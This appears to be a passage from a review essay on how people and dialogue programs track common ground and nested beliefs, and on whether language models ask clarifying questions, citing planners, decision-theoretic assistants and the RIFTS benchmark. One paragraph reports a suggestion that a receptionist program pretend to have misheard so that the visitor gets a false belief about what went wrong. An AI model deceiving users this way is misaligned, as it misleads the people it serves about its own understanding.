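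Barr and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*. They separately varied whether each person's view allowed the listener to identify the object early. Listeners did so only if both views allowed it. When the views conflicted, listeners looked less often at the right object and responded more slowly. A weighted average of the two views doesn't predict this, because a clue useful from only one view should still give the right object some advantage. Barr and colleagues suggest that people either stop drawing such inferences when the views conflict or have trouble using two incompatible views at once. Either way, an intermediate result may sometimes reflect disruption rather than a weighing of evidence.

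### Separate models of self and other

In Heller and Brown-Schmidt's theory, each person keeps one model of what they know and another of what they assume their partner knows, limited to what is relevant at the moment. A continuous process compares the two models and picks out similarities and differences. Common ground is one of the temporary results of this comparison, rather than something people store.

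Their evidence for separate models comes from experiments like the one with the crayon and from studies of memory. The listener's false belief that the crayon is a Lego block affects what the speaker says, but it can't be part of their common ground, because the speaker doesn't share it. People also remember their own remarks better than their partner's, so the two partners remember the same conversation differently.

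Questions show that a person's model of their partner has to include things that only the partner knows, and that people use shared and unshared knowledge together. Suppose Abbi and Ilana have a game board on which each can see some animals that the other can't. Ilana asks, "What's below the pig with the hat?" Abbi has to consider the pigs they can both see to work out which one Ilana means, then look at something only Abbi can see to answer. Eye-tracking experiments show that listeners use this difference quickly. If there are two pigs, they start looking at the one above an animal unknown to the speaker before they hear which pig it is.

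A record of common ground, whether graded or one-bit, isn't enough to explain this. Ilana could use it to work out that the answer isn't mutually known, but the same is true of countless things that Abbi doesn't know. A parent who wants to know whether a child brushed his teeth will ask the child, not the dentist, even if the parent has discussed them far more often with the dentist. The parent has to judge who is likely to know the answer, not just what they already share with each person.

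On this theory, Ann needs to judge how likely Bob is to know the room number, not how likely it is to be common ground. She can revise that judgment whenever he gives her new evidence. If only one fact about him matters, her model of him may be as simple as Galati and Brennan's single bit.

Two models still aren't enough to prevent every misunderstanding. If Ann finds Bob's red circle in the newspaper without his knowing, she can compare her beliefs with his and conclude that both have *Monkey Business* in mind. She might then ask her question without realizing that it will mislead him. To avoid this, her model of Bob must include what he thinks she believes. Barr and colleagues' results raise another problem for the theory. If people struggle to use two incompatible views at once, a process that continuously compares them may fail when the views differ most.

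Most of these experiments also give people little reason to be uncertain. In the standard task, a screen or a colored background shows exactly what the partner can see, so a yes-or-no record of what is shared would be enough. Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *Tracking minds in communication*, point out that people in real conversations usually have to infer what a partner knows. They review experiments in which listeners had to infer both what the speaker could see and what the speaker meant from the same words. Adults were surprisingly good at it. If someone says "the Dalmatian" when "the dog" would seem to be enough, listeners can infer that the speaker probably knows about another dog.

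## What an artificial agent can afford to track

Suppose a program takes over Ann's side of the conversation. Each time Bob speaks, it has to update its record of his beliefs before it can reply. It can't store an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and even the first few levels can take a lot of computation.

The program needs one set of beliefs about the task, another for what it thinks Bob believes, another for what it thinks Bob thinks it believes, and so on. With a single partner, five levels take five sets. In a three-way conversation, each participant has two others to think about, so the number of sets doubles at each level. As Bryan McEleney notes in *Multilogues*, part of a 2006 thesis on planning dialogues, the model then becomes a binary tree instead of a list. Five levels take 31 sets in a group of three and 7,381 in a group of ten.

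Probabilities require more storage. Each set of probabilities for ten yes-or-no facts needs ten numbers if the facts are independent, but 1,023 if they may depend on one another.

Defaults don't need these numbers, but a program may never finish applying them. For example, a default rule might be that when someone speaks, everyone present believes that person spoke. If everyone also believes the rule, the program can apply it within Bob's beliefs, then within the beliefs he attributes to others, and so on without end. Thomason's axiom is useful to a logician because it yields every level of belief in this way, but a program has to stop at some level.

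### Three kinds of belief instead of a series

Taylor, in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues*, stops at the third level. For each fact, the program stores at most three things:

- whether it believes the fact itself
- whether it thinks its partner believes it
- a *residual mutual belief*, which is a single entry for all the deeper levels together

If both partners have all three, they mutually believe the fact.

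Taylor assumes that the partners cooperate, so one entry can replace the deeper levels. The partners may have private goals, but none that require misleading each other. An honest speaker still needs deeply nested beliefs to plan how a hearer will interpret an utterance, but these have the same content as the shallower ones because the plan the speaker wants the hearer to recognize is part of the speaker's actual plan. According to Taylor, people need to reason about the deeper levels separately only when they deceive or try to detect deception.

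In the stories about the corrected newspaper, the levels also differ, though nobody lies. Taylor's model handles this by leaving the residual belief undefined when there is evidence that the deeper levels disagree. In the story of the blue pencil mark, the mismatch appears only at depth four, so a program in Ann's place would have the first two entries and an undefined third. It couldn't work out how Bob would misunderstand "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", but it would have a reason to name the film instead. Taylor suggests that people in cooperative settings similarly avoid remarks that depend on such beliefs.

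Taylor planned a compiler that would translate a full logical description of a task into this simpler form. It would turn the rule about speaking into two steps. First, if the program believes that someone spoke, it concludes that its partner believes this too. Then it derives the residual belief from that conclusion. There is no deeper entry, so the rule can't apply again. The compiler would also remove the times that many logics attach to each level, as in "Fred believed at 3pm that Doris believed at 6pm that the cat was out". When two beliefs about beliefs conflict, the program uses the newest evidence instead.

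Taylor's example comes from the Map Task. Doris has the route on her map and describes it to Fred, whose map shows a swamp but no palm beach. The program models Fred:

1. Doris says, "The first part of the route goes left of the palm beach." The program records at all three levels that she said this. It treats every assertion as true, so it records the description at all three levels too.
2. By default, each landmark appears on both maps. The program therefore adds a residual belief that the palm beach does, and concludes that Doris thinks Fred can now find the first part of the route.
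3. Fred can't find it, because he has no palm beach. He says something that shows he hasn't understood, and this newer evidence defeats the default. The program drops the residual belief that he can find that part of the route.
4. Doris describes where the palm beach is in relation to the swamp. Fred can now find the first part of the route, and the program has all three entries for it.

The program keeps a record of the assumptions behind each conclusion, so it can withdraw a default without searching through everything else it believes.

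The single entry for the deeper levels can't represent whose belief it is about. Fred and Doris take it for granted from the start that she knows the route and he doesn't. The program can record that Doris has the route on her map, but it can't record that she and Fred mutually believe this difference exists. Many ordinary conversations, like those between a teacher and a student, depend on such differences.

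The compiler was unfinished when Taylor described it, but Taylor had built a model for the Map Task by hand and reports that the model was fast enough for live dialogue. A general theorem prover working on the full logic was far too slow.

### A planner with probabilities at every level

McEleney (2006), in *PED*, introduces a planner that decides whether a piece of dialogue is worth having. The introductory example is someone who is 90 percent sure that it isn't raining and must decide whether to ask or just go outside. The planner builds a tree of possible moves and replies, estimates the probability of each reply from its nested beliefs, and chooses the move with the best expected result.

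To choose its first move, a planner has to predict its partner's reply, which may depend on what the partner expects the planner to do next. A plan of *n* steps therefore needs *n* levels of nested belief, as McEleney explains in *Mutuality*.

In the main example, a borrower wants a spanner to fix a car. An unambiguous request always gets the right one, but a request for "the spanner" might also refer to a bicycle spanner. McEleney (2006), in *Belief revision*, gives the borrower five levels of belief, because the tree is five moves deep:

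| Level | What it represents | Before | After an unambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the borrower intends to ask for | car spanner 1 | car spanner 1 |
| 2 | What the borrower thinks the lender intends | empty | empty |
| 3 | What the borrower thinks the lender thinks the borrower intends | car spanner 0.7, bicycle spanner 0.3 | car spanner 1 |
| 4 | As level 2, two levels deeper | empty | empty |
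| 5 | As level 3, two levels deeper | car spanner 0.7, bicycle spanner 0.3 | car spanner 1 |

The planner changes nothing after the ambiguous request, because either intention would explain it. Only one intention explains the unambiguous request, so the planner then revises levels 3 and 5 together. It leaves levels 2 and 4 the same because they concern the lender's intentions.

The jump from 0.7 to 1 at both levels depends on the assumption that both agents observe everything either of them does. This assumption also reduces the computation the planner needs. If every second level is the same, the planner can start from two sets of beliefs and copy them to whatever depth it needs, and it can evaluate the tree once instead of from several points of view. McEleney suggests that this may be why people rarely consider more than two levels. The planner still keeps the full list because the levels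 can differ at the start. For example, a customer may expect a travel agent to have typical beliefs when this one has unusual ones.

The planner also treats facts as independent, so it needs ten numbers for ten facts rather than 1,023. But this assumption prevents it from treating one thing Bob missed as evidence that he missed another.

A more serious limitation is that the planner can't handle misconceptions, as McEleney acknowledges in *Belief revision*. Suppose it believes that the meeting is in room 2, and Bob says that it's in room 1. The planner can represent the disagreement at any depth, recording Bob's belief at levels 2, 4, 6 and so on. But its own belief, at level 1, doesn't change, because it has nothing like Perrault's belief transfer rule. For the same reason, it can't expect Bob to change his mind when it tells him that the meeting is in room 2.

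The robots in Briggs and Scheutz's *Multi-modal Belief Updates in Multi-Robot Human-Robot Dialogue Interactions* assume that nobody lies. They believe whatever they can infer from an utterance and drop any earlier belief that conflicts with it. Their beliefs are all-or-nothing, and they infer only one step ahead. This is enough for a small drone to work out its own destination after it overhears an order to the ground robot it is following. The robots can give up a false belief, but a mistaken operator could also make them give up a true one.

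McEleney found in simulations that dialogues were more efficient when the planner had accurate probabilities for the relevant beliefs, and took this as a reason to prefer the planner to more traditional logical models. The simulations show that probabilities matter if a program has good ones, but they don't show how it would get them in a conversation with a person.

### When a question is worth its cost

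A lender who hears the ambiguous request can hand over either spanner or ask which one the borrower means. In McEleney's *Demonstration 3*, asking has an expected value of 86, compared with a reward of 100 for a completed repair before costs. This value stays the same however likely the lender thinks each spanner is, because the borrower's answer identifies the right one. Guessing is better than asking only if the lender is sure enough which spanner the borrower means. McEleney found that allowing the question usually helped, except in some cases where the lender was already leaning toward the right spanner and asked when a guess would have succeeded.

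An agent can make this decision without deeply nested beliefs. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then chose whichever of doing nothing, asking, or going ahead had the highest expected utility.

Suppose an assistant program hears Ann mention a projector and thinks that she may want it in room 2. The table gives the cost of each option in minutes of wasted time, assuming that she answers questions clearly:

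| Option | If Ann wants it there | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Ask her | 1 | 1 |
| Send it | 0 | 20 |

If the probability that she wants the projector is *q*, doing nothing wastes an average of 10*q* minutes, asking takes 1 minute, and sending it wastes an average of 20(1 − *q*) minutes. The program should do nothing if *q* is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.95, and send the projector if it is above 0.95. If sending it by mistake would waste 200 minutes instead of 20, the program should ask until it is 99.5 percent sure.

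The program should also account for how annoying its questions are. Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, give each further question about the same request a larger penalty. If the penalty doubles each time in the projector example, the range of *q* in which asking is best shrinks from 0.1–0.95 to 0.2–0.9 for the second question and 0.4–0.8 for the third. For the fourth, with a penalty of 8 minutes, asking is never best. The program should then send the projector if *q* is above 2/3 and otherwise leave it where it is.

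*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applies this approach to mutual understanding itself. Its system estimates the probability that nothing has gone wrong, and the probability of a failure at each of four levels: whether the listener is attending, has identified the words, has recognized what the speaker means, and is taking up the activity the speaker proposes. The levels resemble Walker's assumptions but have probabilities instead of ranks. *Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) also uses decision theory to define when two people have understood each other well enough to move on, so the standard depends on the consequences of moving on or not.

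They tried the method in the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desk at Microsoft. In one demonstration, a visitor says, "I uh …I need …how do I get to building 25?" The program assigns the highest probability to his wanting a shuttle, with directions close behind, but neither is probable enough to act on. It also infers that it may not have made out his words, because its parser can't handle the false starts. So it replies, "I'm sorry, I may not have heard you properly. Did you want directions?" With only a single overall probability of misunderstanding, the program could have determined that it should ask a question, but not which one.

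This takes much less computation than a nested model, because the program keeps five probabilities for the state of the conversation, while McEleney's planner keeps a set of beliefs for each level. But the five states leave out what the visitor thinks the program has understood, which matters for one of Paek and Horvitz's suggestions. In a survey, 104 people preferred a receptionist who asked them to repeat a request to one who asked for more information. Paek and Horvitz therefore consider having the program pretend to have misheard when it didn't understand. The visitor might then repeat the same words more loudly, because the program has given him a false belief about what went wrong.

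The program also needs good estimates of how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Paek and Horvitz got their estimates from interviews, surveys and videotapes of receptionists, and set up the first models by hand. LookOut offered the simpler option of letting users set the two thresholds themselves.

### How people decide whether to ask

People's questions partly fit this theory. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were many drinks, people asked more often if they had no idea which kind the customer preferred, but when there were few, they tended to list them all.

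One would expect this from people who weigh their *expected regret*, the average amount they lose by acting now instead of with full information. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and let a list of the right kind be worth 1 and a list of the wrong kind 0. A full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the value lost because of its length. Listing only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε and listing everything has a regret of δ, so the better choice has the smaller of the two. If ε is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, asking a question could gain at most 0.1, but if δ rises to 0.5, it could gain up to 0.4.

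In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to take various actions, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one case, a friend in a kitchen tells them to get a pot from "the cabinet". Adding a second possible target raised the average rating for asking a question by about 20 points, but adding a third made no further difference. Ratings for acting without asking fell by 26 points with the second target and by another 8 with the third. When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for asking rose by only 4 or 5 points.

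Someone who tracks probabilities, rather than only whether there is any uncertainty, could still respond the same way to two cabinets and three. A guess between two cabinets already has an even chance of being wrong, which could be enough to pass their threshold for asking. The decline in direct action suggests that people do notice the amount of uncertainty, even if it doesn't change how readily they ask.

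### What language models do

*MindDial* (Qiu, Zhu and Zheng, 2023) was an early attempt to give a neural dialogue system an explicit model of its partner. It used a game in which two players each have a private list of friends and have to find the one friend on both lists. The system tracked what the speaker believed, what the speaker thought the other player believed, and a "common belief" that it calculated from the difference between the two.

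The first two worked fairly well. Depending on the type of network, the system scored 62 to 77 out of 100 at predicting how each remark changed these beliefs, compared with 33 for random guessing. The common belief was graded from 0 to 1, but the grade measured how likely the speaker was to mention something next. This isn't a degree of mutual belief, because a speaker may well mention something that the other player doesn't yet believe.

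*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines later systems by counting what assistants and users did in real conversations. It compares two collections of chats with OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels on a sample.

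| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that the models asked for clarification a third as often as people did, but the people in that comparison were the models' users. Human assistants asked no more often than the models, though their users had to correct them far less. The human assistants also had narrower tasks, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the collections make direct comparisons difficult. The figures are therefore better evidence that misunderstandings were common with the models than that a human assistant would have asked more questions.

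Early trouble also tended to continue. In WildChat, users tried to fix a misunderstanding in 12 percent of their first turns, for instance by rephrasing an earlier request. After such a turn, the chance that they would try again in the next was 30 percent. The models also produced many acknowledgements, such as repeating part of the request. Walker's ranking treats a repetition as good evidence that the listener has heard, and a user may also take it as a sign of understanding. But it is a poor sign of understanding if the user often has to correct the assistant afterward.

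To compare models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict how users would continue, and selected requests for which its predictions were correct and confident. A reply counts as right if it asks for clarification where the researchers expect a misunderstanding, asks a follow-up question where they expect the user to build on the answer, and otherwise does neither.

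The models scored 23 percent on average, below the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 25 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27 percent. The models almost never asked a question, so they were right on 96 percent of the requests that needed none but on only 2 percent of the others. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how often the models of late 2026 ask.

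Some of the scoring is also debatable. A model could usefully answer "What causes tailbone pain?" with a short list of causes, but RIFTS treats the request as needing clarification and would mark any such list wrong. The benchmark scores each reply as right or wrong, and the labels for the chats record only whether an act is present. Neither measures how well the user and the model understand each other, which Roque and Traum's degrees of grounding are meant to measure.

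A model that doesn't ask may have failed to detect that a request was ambiguous, or it may have detected the ambiguity but learned in training to answer anyway. Or it may give little weight to the length of its answers. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' calculation, someone for whom δ is close to zero should list everything and never ask, however uncertain they are. The models' habit of giving more than users asked for fits this explanation, though the user has to read the long answer. All three explanations would produce the same low score, so we can't tell from the score whether a model represents common ground as all-or-nothing, by degrees, or at all.

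Shaikh and colleagues also added an instruction to ask a question whenever their predictor expected one to be useful. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54 percent, well above every model without the instruction. The result shows that the model could ask when told to, but not that it could recognize the need by itself, because the predictor determined when to give the instruction and a similar predictor had selected the test requests.

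RIFTS tests only the first reply to an opening request. It doesn't test whether a model retains what it and the user have settled, corrects a user's false assumption, or can coordinate with another model. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with epistemic friction come closer to testing the first of these, but if a model does better when given a summary of the beliefs involved, it may lack its own record of them or have one it doesn't use.

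Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to separate some of these explanations. One could keep a request equally ambiguous while changing how inconvenient a long answer would be or how much harm a mistake would do. A model that never detects the ambiguity should respond the same way each time, but one that tracks it and weighs these consequences should start to respond with clarifying questions as they get worse.
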